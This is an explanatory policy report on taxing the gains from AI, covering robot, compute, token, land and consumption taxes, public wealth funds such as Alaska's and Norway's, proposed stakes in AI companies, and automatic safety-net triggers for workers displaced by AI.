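A consumption tax applies to all spending, whether the money came from a salary or from shares. With a tax of 25 per cent, $100 buys $80 of goods, so in the model the tax is equivalent to taking 20 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of existing wealth. It does not reduce the return on saving. Someone who invests the $100 at 5 per cent can buy $84 of goods a year later, which is 5 per cent more than $80. A 20 per cent tax on capital income would cut that return to 4 per cent.

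Households bear most of a consumption tax, and it falls harder on poorer ones because they spend a larger share of their income. A government can offset this by paying everyone an equal cash sum from the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. People could avoid such a high rate by buying from traders who do not declare their sales, or by doing more for themselves. Pensioners would also have reason to complain, because they already paid tax on the wages they saved and would pay again when they spent the money.

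A bigger problem with a consumption tax is that a billionaire who spends 1 per cent of her income and reinvests the rest pays very little. Growiec and colleagues find that such a tax reduces inequality less than a tax aimed at capital. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems own the capital and use its output to build more AI, so people consume hardly any of it. Taxing capital directly then becomes the best option. Taking more now leaves less to grow, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest version, the best annual tax on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, roughly 4 per cent. Under other plausible assumptions about how willing people are to wait, it is 11 per cent. These figures illustrate a principle and are not rates that any government should adopt now.

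Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad or make less of it. Landowners bear the tax through lower land prices and can do little to avoid it except dispute the valuation. Assessors have to value a site separately from the data centre on it, which can be difficult. Growiec and colleagues note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so a land tax could not replace wage taxes soon. But local revenue can be substantial. Fortune's commentary reports that Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' tax burdens in 2025 partly because of property tax from data centres.

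Energy taxes are easy to collect because meters already record how much electricity a building uses. AI companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, and could avoid the rest by using more efficient chips or moving to another country. A tax on all electricity would also raise costs for households and steelworks unrelated to AI.

### The robot tax

A robot tax would make it more expensive to replace people with machines, whereas American tax law currently makes it cheaper. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that taxes took between a quarter and a third of the return to labour, but only about 5 per cent of the return to equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts.

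Taxing labour more heavily than machines could be wasteful. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and $130 after it, while a machine that does the same job costs $120 before tax and $126 after it. The employer saves $4 by buying the machine, although the machine uses $20 more of society's resources. Acemoglu and his co-authors concluded that the United States automates too much, and that the best remedy is to tax labour less and capital more. A special tax on automation would be useful mainly if governments could not make that broader reform.

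The standard argument against any robot tax comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They argued that governments should not tax what companies use in production, because this makes the whole economy less productive, and governments can redistribute more money by taxing people's income or spending instead. Korinek and Lockwood accept this for most of the transition, so they would tax a household's robot cleaner but not a factory's welding robot.

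The result assumes that governments have good enough taxes to redistribute income afterwards, and two later papers relax that assumption. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, divides workers into those with routine jobs, which robots can take over, and those without. In the model, older routine workers cannot change occupation, and a robot tax redistributes income to them by protecting their wages. An ordinary income tax cannot target them in this way because it treats everyone with the same income alike. Young people can still choose a different career, so the best tax on robots in the model is zero once the older workers have retired.

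In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar view using a more general method. They compare how much a robot tax would narrow the wage gap with how much it would reduce output. Using estimates of how industrial robots had affected American wages, they calculate a best tax rate of about 1 to 4 per cent. They also show that this rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality rises, contrary to what most supporters of a robot tax would expect.

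These results justify a small or temporary tax that gives more time to people who cannot easily retrain, such as a 58-year-old machinist, but not relying on robot taxes for a large part of public revenue. The evidence comes from industrial robots, and AI may displace office workers much faster or leave them fewer safe occupations to move into. A robot tax could also encourage inventors to design tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but Korinek and Lockwood point out that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

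Defining a robot for tax purposes is harder than setting the rate. A welding arm probably counts, but so might a cash machine, a dishwasher or a spreadsheet. A law that covers only physical machines misses the software that threatens office work, while one that covers any labour-saving software covers nearly all software. Legislators could instead tax companies that dismiss staff after automating, but a new company that had never employed anyone would pay nothing, which would put older rivals at a disadvantage. Companies could also buy the automated service from a supplier abroad. A government can avoid most of these problems by taxing all equipment a little more and wages a little less, as Acemoglu and his co-authors prefer.

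### Computing power and AI tokens

Governments could also tax computing power, since chips are easier to define than robots. The owners of AI hardware would pay the tax and pass part of it on to customers. Korinek and Lockwood's scheme treats this as a tax on productive capital, which would discourage companies from building data centres. It therefore belongs mainly to a later stage, when AI systems absorb most of the economy's resources. Owners could avoid the tax by building data centres in another country and selling the service over the internet.

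Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries would cap the total number of robots and chips, then auction permits to build them. Citizens would receive the auction proceeds, and companies could trade the permits. In their model, this is equivalent to taxing hardware and paying everyone a basic income. Because a company needs the permit before it builds, it has fewer chances to hide the asset later. But the plan depends on countries agreeing to the cap and inspectors being able to enforce it.

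A token tax would apply to the text, images or video that AI models generate. It works like a consumption tax if only final users pay it. A student using a chatbot would pay the tax, but a law firm using it to serve clients would not, because its clients would pay tax on the final bill. Without that exemption, the tax would accumulate at every stage of production and encourage companies to do everything in-house. Users could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on their own computers. Developers could avoid a charge per token by making each token carry more text.

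Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax might initially reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, because AI ownership is so concentrated. They rank it as the least effective of the options they consider in the long run, because it taxes software, whose share of income shrinks towards zero in their model unless hardware keeps pace.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that taxing AI would raise too little to solve the government's fiscal problems. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, so even a 100 per cent tax that changed nobody's behaviour would not cover the federal deficit. A 10 per cent tax would raise $140 billion under the same assumption, about 2 per cent of federal revenue. Covering the whole deficit is an unfair test for any single tax, and AI spending would be far larger if AI had replaced most wages. But Cato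 is right that a tax on AI could not pay for large new benefits today, and that high rates would drive some development abroad.

### Credits for employers that keep their staff

Governments could also slow the loss of wages with a tax credit for retaining and retraining workers, like the one OpenAI proposes. For example, a company might receive a credit worth 15 per cent of the wages of staff it had retrained for new work.

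The cost of a credit for keeping workers depends on how cheaply AI can do their jobs. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year and an AI system could do the same work for $50,000, a $10,000 credit is enough to make keeping the clerk worthwhile. If the AI system's price falls to $20,000, the credit has to rise to $40,000. The government would have to pay more just as it was losing income tax revenue. A credit therefore suits a period of adjustment much better than a permanent fall in the value of labour.

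Many employers would also claim the credit for people they never intended to dismiss. This happened in the United States with the pandemic-era Employee Retention Credit, which cost far more than Congress had expected and attracted so many improper claims that the tax authority stopped processing new ones in September 2023. Limiting the credit to wages above a company's previous total would waste less money, but it would give nothing to a struggling company that avoided half of its planned redundancies.

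Growiec and colleagues calculate that spending the proceeds of a capital tax on wage subsidies reduces inequality less than paying everyone an equal sum, because people with higher wages get more of the subsidy. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which finds that governments should tie support to work only if work has benefits that people do not fully consider when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or daily structure. Those benefits could be large, in which case support tied to work would provide something that cash alone cannot.

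### Countries that buy their AI abroad

Most countries do not have a leading AI company to tax. When a Portuguese furniture retailer replaces its customer-service staff with an American AI model, Portugal loses the income tax and social contributions on their wages, while most of the profit from the model is booked by a company abroad. A higher Portuguese corporate tax would raise little from that profit.

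Some governments already use digital services taxes, which charge large online companies a percentage of the revenue they earn from local users. The French rate is 3 per cent and the British rate 2 per cent. A company owes the tax wherever it books its profits, so it can avoid paying only by leaving the market or staying below the revenue threshold. But because the tax ignores costs, a 3 per cent rate takes 30 per cent of the profit of a company with a 10 per cent margin, and a company that is losing money still pays. These taxes mainly cover advertising, search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so many AI subscriptions would fall outside them unless legislators changed the definitions.

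The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response, including on French wine after France adopted its tax in 2019. In June 2025, Canada withdrew its tax within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it. A country that sells a lot to the United States could easily lose more in exports than it gained from taxing AI, especially if it acted alone.

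Value-added tax (VAT) is a less provocative way to tax AI where people use it, because it applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. Many countries already require foreign companies to charge VAT on digital services, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend using these systems. Businesses can normally reclaim the VAT they pay, so the Portuguese retailer would owe nothing extra on its AI model, but its customers would pay the tax on the furniture they bought. The Trump administration has complained about VAT too, but it is much harder to portray as an attack on American technology because it applies to shops throughout the country.

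VAT could replace some of the lost revenue, but it would fall mostly on Portuguese consumers, not on the foreign owners of the AI. To collect revenue from profits that had left the country, Portugal would need to tax multinational companies according to their sales in Portugal, which would work much better if other countries agreed to do the same. Otherwise, each government would have to weigh the extra revenue against the risk of retaliation, and a large market such as the European Union could take that risk more easily than Portugal could alone.

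## How would a public wealth fund work, and who would pay into it?

A government can also collect part of the gains from AI through a public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets on behalf of citizens and uses the returns to pay for public services or send people money. If income shifted from wages to capital, the fund's income would rise without Congress raising a tax. But a fund helps households only if it is large, and the American proposals range from a stake worth about $125 per person to half of every sizeable AI company.

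### What a fund's designers have to decide

Alaska and Norway built their funds with oil money. A government without oil can put in tax revenue, make companies hand over shares, accept gifts or borrow. Borrowing is quick, but the fund keeps only the difference between what it earns and the interest it owes. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 per cent and earned 7 per cent by investing it, it would make $25 billion a year, or about $73 for each of roughly 342 million residents. In a year when shares fell by 30 per cent, it would lose $300 billion and still owe the interest.

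The choice of assets depends on who is likely to profit from AI. A fund that owns only AI developers does best if those companies keep most of the gains. A broad index fund, which owns a small piece of every large listed company, also benefits if the gains go to banks and retailers that use AI.

Shares usually carry votes. A government that owns 5 per cent of a company's shares has little influence over it, but one that owns 50 per cent could choose at least half the directors. Designers who want only the money can give the fund non-voting shares, but some supporters of public ownership want the votes at least as much as the money.

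A payout rule limits how much the government can spend from the fund each year. If investments return 7 per cent and inflation is 3 per cent, a fund can spend about 4 per cent a year indefinitely without shrinking in real terms. Many funds apply the percentage to an average of several years' values, which makes payments steadier. Suppose a fund has been worth $100 billion for four years and then drops to $70 billion. A 4 per cent rule would cut spending from $4 billion to $2.8 billion if it used the latest value, but only to about $3.8 billion if it used a five-year average.

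The fund needs protection from politicians, who may want to spend its capital before an election or invest it in a failing factory in an important district. Independent managers, published accounts and legal limits on withdrawals help, but a legislature can usually change the law that established these safeguards.

### Alaska and Norway

Fortune (2026) puts the Alaska Permanent Fund at $91 billion, or about $123,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. The fund has accumulated oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. This year's dividend is $1,200.

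The payments vary a lot. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included one-off help with energy costs, but most of the variation comes from political decisions. A formula tied to the fund's earnings set the dividend until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment to help close a budget gap. Legislators have negotiated the amount ever since.

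Alaska law now lets the legislature draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, and legislators have to divide that money among the dividend, schools and other services. Paying $1,200 each to about 600,000 people would total about $720 million, less than 1 per cent of the fund. The state constitution prevents legislators from spending the fund's principal but does not guarantee the dividend.

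A common objection to such payments is that people will work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They combined data from other states into a "synthetic" Alaska whose employment closely matched the real state's before 1982, then compared the two after the dividend began. The share of people with jobs was almost the same in both. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, an increase of about 17 per cent.

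Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans worked less because they had more money, but that spending the dividends locally created jobs in places like shops and restaurants. Their study is good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year does not lead large numbers of people to stop working, but much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on. Alaska's dividend also brought oil money into the local economy, whereas a national AI dividend would mostly move money from shareholders to other Americans, so it could boost spending less.

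Norway's fund is far larger. It held about 21 trillion kroner (a little over $2 trillion) at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Under Norway's fiscal rule, the government can spend roughly 3 per cent of the fund a year on average. The money goes into the national budget, so Norwegians receive public services and lower taxes rather than individual payments.

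Norway's fund invests only abroad and owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so Norwegian ministers rarely regulate the companies it invests in. Politics still affects it, though. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly out of concern that they might force the fund to sell large American technology companies.

Alaska and Norway built their funds on a resource the state already owned. Shareholders own America's AI companies, so a similar fund there needs a justification for claiming part of them. Sanders's bill describes AI as a public resource because developers trained it on humanity's books, code, conversations and research. This is a reasonable argument for some public claim, but it does not show how large the claim should be. Drug companies also build on generations of public research, but few people conclude that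 the public should own half of each one.

### Altman's 2021 plan and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI's April paper left policymakers and companies to work out the financing, but Altman had been much more specific five years earlier. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay it 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution of money and shares.

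A company with 975 shares could pay the tax by issuing 25 new ones. It would not need any cash, but its existing shareholders would own 97.5 per cent of the company instead of all of it. If it did this every year, they would own about 78 per cent after ten years and slightly less than half after 28.

Altman estimated that 250 million adults could each receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that the value of companies and land would roughly double. His figure is high because the plan taxes land and large companies of every kind, and distributes the whole levy each year. The plan would spread the gains even if they went to companies that used AI but didn't build it. It would also be a permanent tax on wealth, with the same problem of valuing private companies, and would take shares even from a company that was losing money.

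*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that AI companies make a binding commitment in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

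World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with $200 billion in profits would give away only $800 million. A company with $2 trillion in profits would give away about $171 billion, or roughly $21 for each person in the world.

Companies might agree to the clause because it costs them little unless they become richer than any company in history. It also doesn't apply to ordinary profits, so it should hardly discourage investment. But it would be hard to enforce, because a company earning $2 trillion a year would have excellent lawyers and a strong reason to move its profits into a business that had never signed. The clause would also do nothing about a large shift from wages to profits if the profits were spread over many companies.

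### The 5 per cent stake

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Altman suggested the government hold equal stakes in the leading American developers through a single vehicle. Anthropic, Google and Meta could take part, though it was unclear whether they would agree. CNBC had reported that Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. The News International's *OpenAI seeks to hand Trump administration a 5% stake under new proposal* adds that the vehicle would resemble Alaska's fund.

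OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its March funding round, so a 5 per cent stake was worth about $42.6 billion. Under Altman's 2021 plan, the company would hand over almost as much in two years and then continue paying. The newer proposal is a much smaller commitment but would be far easier to carry out.

### Sanders's bill

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would give the government a 50 per cent stake in any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Each company would issue new shares to the fund, so one with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. If it later gave a million shares to its staff, it would have to give the fund a million more. A company that underpaid could end up owing 60 per cent.

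Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from their other businesses. Google, for example, would have to split its AI business from advertising, with no shared directors or joint ventures. Ninety days is very little time to divide a company whose search engine, advertising and AI models all run on the same computers.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and send representatives to company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These representatives could put those goals ahead of the company's financial interests. Sanders told reporters that the public needed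 the ability "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the bill's $200 million threshold probably covers companies well beyond the industry's leaders. The threshold could also discourage companies from growing. If a robotics start-up worth $4 billion had receipts of $199 million, its owners would lose $2 billion by selling another $2 million of robots. Some companies would stay small or sell to a foreign buyer, although the bill tries to stop companies from moving abroad.

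Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but it would apply to every future company that crossed the threshold. Because the government would take half of each success and bear none of the losses, the levy could deter investment in new AI companies, as in the earlier example of ten start-ups.

The bill might also be challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might contest its constitutionality. It gives no grounds, but some are fairly obvious. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and shareholders could argue that a forced transfer of half a company counts as such a taking. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be impractical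 here. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax, meaning a tax on an activity, which would avoid that requirement, but a judge might decide that it is really a direct tax on owning property.

### Anthropic's fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund would receive another 2 per cent of the shares, if the board agreed, for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed.

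The fund's share could depend heavily on how that rule defines a step. Suppose Anthropic becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each step is 50 per cent above the previous one, the company passes five steps and the fund's share reaches 15 per cent. If each step adds half of the baseline value, the company passes 18 steps and the share reaches 41 per cent. Anthropic has said it will publish the thresholds later.

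Anthropic's "public benefit" fund would be a company owned wholly by Anthropic, not by the public, so Anthropic would decide who benefits. Anthropic is considering large donations to non-profits or "direct distributions to specific populations", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. It has ruled out lobbying and political donations. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

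Anthropic can set up this fund without waiting for Congress, and it could help people in poor countries whom an American fund would probably exclude. Anthropic says about 20 per cent of its shares will serve public purposes, including the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity and a programme that matches staff donations. The fund may be very good philanthropy, but it is a weak substitute for a public wealth fund because nobody outside the company would have a right to a payment and a future board could be less generous.

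### How much would each person receive?

A simple formula gives the yearly payment to each resident:

payment = payout rate × public stake × value of the companies ÷ population

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 50 per cent stake in the companies his bill covers would be worth $7 trillion. At that valuation, the companies would be worth $14 trillion in total, and a 5 per cent stake would be worth $700 billion. The table applies a 4 per cent payout to each American proposal and, for comparison, to the funds in Alaska and Norway, which follow different rules in practice.

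| Fund or stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| Alaska's fund | $91 billion | $123,000 | $4,900 |
| Norway's fund | About $2.1 trillion | $375,000 | $15,000 |

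A payment of $5 a year would not help anyone who had lost a job. For a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI alone to pay each resident $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth about $171 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Sanders's office bases its promise of more than $1,000 per resident on a 5 per cent payout, which would require $350 billion a year. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend, so the companies would need to distribute $700 billion a year in total. Large American companies typically pay annual dividends of a little over 1 per cent of their market value. At 1.2 per cent, each resident would receive about $245. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The commissioners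 could press for higher dividends, but that would leave the companies less money for research and data centres.

The $7 trillion estimate also depends on investors valuing the companies just as highly after the government took half the votes. They probably wouldn't, because public directors could sacrifice profits for other goals. Those sacrifices might be worthwhile, for instance if they prevented a dangerous release, but they would reduce the fund's payouts.

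These payments would become enough to live on only if the fund grew very rapidly. A payment of $1,000 a month at a 4 per cent payout would require a fund of about $103 trillion, nearly 15 times Sanders's estimate. If the fund grew by 3 per cent a year above inflation after making its payments, it would take about 91 years to reach that size. At 10 per cent it would take 28 years, and at 20 per cent about 15.

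Growth of 20 per cent a year for that long would be extraordinary, but AI that could do every job would be extraordinary too. An AI fund would therefore be more like insurance than a new welfare programme. It would pay little if AI proved to be an ordinary technology, but could pay a great deal if AI owners captured much of a far larger economy. Governments would still need another way to help people who lost their jobs in the meantime, such as cash support funded by general taxes.

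### Can the government regulate a company it owns?

Owning part of an AI company gives the government a reason to protect it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that officials use export controls to decide where the chipmaker Nvidia can sell its products, so they could raise or lower the value of a government stake.

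Part of this conflict already exists, because the government takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits. But it taxes their rivals too, so it has little financial reason to favour one company over another. A stake in selected companies gives it a reason. The American Action Forum worries that a government shareholder would protect incumbents and the well-connected. If Washington owned 5 per cent of four leading developers, for example, a start-up with a much cheaper model would threaten all four investments.

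The conflict grows with the size of the fund's stake. Suppose a new safety rule would reduce the value of AI companies by 10 per cent. A fund that owned 5 per cent of the companies in Sanders's estimate would lose $70 billion, or about $205 per resident. A fund that owned 50 per cent would lose about $2,050 per resident, and voters would be much more likely to object to the rule.

Sanders would reply that public votes make companies safer from the inside, so the government would depend less on outside regulation. This could work if the commissioners were competent and independent. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, and the bill prohibits them from coordinating the conduct of competing companies. They would find it hard to obey that prohibition, since the same seven people would vote half the shares in every competitor. A president who won control of the commission would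 gain considerable power over the whole industry. Non-voting shares would remove that danger along with the safety benefit that Sanders wants.

Companies could also treat a public stake as insurance against regulation. Avcioglu describes OpenAI's proposal as an attempt to ease political pressure in Washington. If a law would halve OpenAI's value, its owners would roughly break even by giving up 5 per cent of the company to make that law 10 percentage points less likely. Altman may still sincerely want the public to share in the profits. Congress could reduce the risk of companies using a stake to avoid regulation by requiring the same contribution from every large company and promising nothing in return. A privately negotiated deal is more worrying because outsiders cannot tell what each side expects.

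### Bailouts and a fall in AI shares

Governments also find it hard to let companies fail when voters own part of them. Sanders's bill prohibits the fund from rescuing AI companies or other failing firms, but Congress could still rescue them with ordinary tax revenue. Pressure to do so would be strongest if millions of people relied on the dividend. A smaller stake and a payout rule that reduces payments gradually would make a rescue easier to refuse.

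AI shares are risky to rely on. The Congressional Research Service notes that canals, railways and the early internet all attracted excessive investment before prices fell. America's technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost nearly 80 per cent of its value between 2000 and 2002. If the companies in Sanders's estimate fell as far, a $7 trillion fund would shrink to $1.4 trillion and the yearly payment would drop from $820 to about $165.

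Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. This is true in that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the losses would still hurt families that had counted on the dividend and states that had cut other benefits because of it. The objection is stronger against a fund that buys AI shares with borrowed money, because the debt would remain after the shares lost their value.

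### Index funds and individual accounts

A broad index fund would be safer and would still include a lot of AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that large technology companies with significant AI activities, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The other companies in the index would benefit if AI's profits went to the companies that use it. A broad fund would also give the government less reason to favour a particular developer.

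But diversification weakens the insurance. If AI displaces most workers, for example, $2,000 of AI shares might grow to $20,000, and $2,000 in an index fund to $6,000. If AI disappoints, the AI shares might fall to $400 and the index fund to $1,800. The AI shares therefore do better than the index fund when people have lost their wages. This argument works only if the fund picks the right companies, and economic models differ on whether software developers, chip owners or landowners would gain most from full automation. A broad fund that added private AI companies as they grew would be a sensible compromise, since an ordinary index fund cannot own them before they go public.

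Universal basic capital would go further by giving each person an ownership stake of their own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one option. The United States already has a small version for children. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 provides a $1,000 federal deposit for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track American shares. Children generally cannot withdraw the money before age 18. At a return of 5 per cent above inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by then.

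Personal accounts are harder for a legislature to raid than a central fund, and no official gets to vote a huge block of shares. The main danger is that poorer people sell early. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings. Locking the accounts for several years would reduce this problem, but people who lost their jobs during that time couldn't use the money.

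A one-time distribution would also leave out everyone born later. Altman's 2021 plan avoids this by collecting new shares every year. Locked accounts invested in a broad index look better than a central AI fund for a country mainly worried about political interference. A central fund is better if the priority is keeping the wealth together for future generations or helping the people who need it most.

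### What Washington has done

President Trump proposed a federal wealth fund in February 2025, but Fortune reports that his administration has made little progress on it. It has instead bought stakes in individual companies. The largest was about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, bought in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Intel had already been awarded most of that money in grants.

CBS News, citing the Cato Institute, reported in December that the government had stakes in 41 companies. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, only 15 of these deals had closed, four had partly closed, and 22 had only been announced. CBS News also cites a February estimate that the government had committed about $10 billion in total, or less than $30 per resident. The stakes serve mainly to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and citizens receive no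 dividend from them.

Trump has shown interest in extending the approach to AI. In June he told reporters that he would meet AI companies to discuss how "pieces could be given to the American public", and he has called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing". The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July.

Trump has since turned his attention to Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have loved a stake but did not want to get sued, and on 1 December Semafor reported that officials took the idea seriously. The administration had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the idea on the grounds that Nvidia doesn't need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Trump also owns Nvidia shares. The White House says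 outside institutions manage his investments independently, but a federal purchase could still raise the value of his shares.

Sanders's bill has not become law and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, though he could introduce it again. Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass under Republican control. A narrower measure, Section 1051 of the Senate's annual defence bill, has a better chance. It would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries through 2037. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Another section would require the Pentagon to give Congress the full terms of its past investments within 30 days.

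DeHaven expects Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, to investigate the deals, and some have already requested documents. But they may not simply want to sell the stakes. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use the government's holdings for their own goals, looking ahead to the 2028 election.

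## What could support people who lose work to AI?

A public stake in AI companies could take decades to pay anyone enough to live on, so people who lost their jobs before then would need other help. Many of the workers most exposed to AI could probably cope with changing jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored occupations on how well their workers could handle such a change. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median. Another version of the study, which covers fewer occupations, puts 3.3 million people in the most vulnerable group. The scores describe whole occupations, so they can miss a clerk who has no savings but whose colleagues have plenty. They also give little indication of what would happen if millions of people had to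 change jobs at once.

### How an automatic trigger would work

OpenAI's "adaptive safety net" would provide extra help without waiting for Congress to vote. A law of this kind needs an indicator, a threshold at which a benefit starts, and a rule for ending the benefit. OpenAI suggests using unemployment rates and "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement", according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*.

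A natural model is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed in 2019 to start automatic payments at the beginning of a recession. The calculation is simple:

reading = average unemployment rate over the last three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

Payments would start when the reading reached 0.5 percentage points. For example, if the lowest unemployment rate in the past year had been 4.2 per cent, they would start when the average reached 4.7 per cent.

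The rule works well for recessions, which raise unemployment quickly across most of the economy. Job losses from AI might instead be concentrated in one group or build up slowly. The table applies the rule to some invented cases in a labour force of 170 million, assuming nothing else changes.

| Case | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A recession raises unemployment from 4.2% to 5.2% within a year | 1.0 | Payments start |
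| Unemployment among 12 million people aged 22 to 25 rises from 7% to 11% within a year | 0.28 | Nothing happens |
| 700,000 of 2.8 million customer-service workers lose their jobs and find no others | 0.41 | Nothing happens |
| Unemployment rises by 0.4 points a year for five years, from 4.2% to 6.2% | 0.4 | Nothing happens |
| Unemployment reaches 8% and stays there for more than a year | 0 | Payments stop, if the same rule ends them |

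In the second case, 480,000 more young people are out of work and the rule still doesn't respond. The rule also misses people who give up looking for a job, because official statistics no longer count them as unemployed. This could be a serious problem, because in Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI raises the unemployment rate by 2 percentage points over three decades but lowers the share of people in the labour force by 4 percentage points.

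The last case shows why a trigger needs a separate ending rule. OpenAI would end the extra help once conditions stabilised, but unemployment can stabilise at 8 per cent. America had this problem with Extended Benefits, which has lengthened unemployment insurance in hard-hit states since 1970. The programme compares a state's unemployment with earlier years, so after the 2008 financial crisis some states risked losing the benefit because their unemployment had stopped rising, though it was still high. Congress let them use an earlier year for the comparison. A better ending rule would continue payments until unemployment had fallen most of the way back to its level before the rise.

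Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties policy responses to the level of unemployment rather than to changes in it. It recommends preparatory measures at about 5 per cent unemployment, expanded income support at about 10 per cent, and new forms of redistribution if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Even a slow rise would eventually reach these levels. But going from 5 to 10 per cent would put about 8.5 million more Americans out of work, and some of them would need help long before unemployment reached 10 per cent. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, though it does not set thresholds for them.

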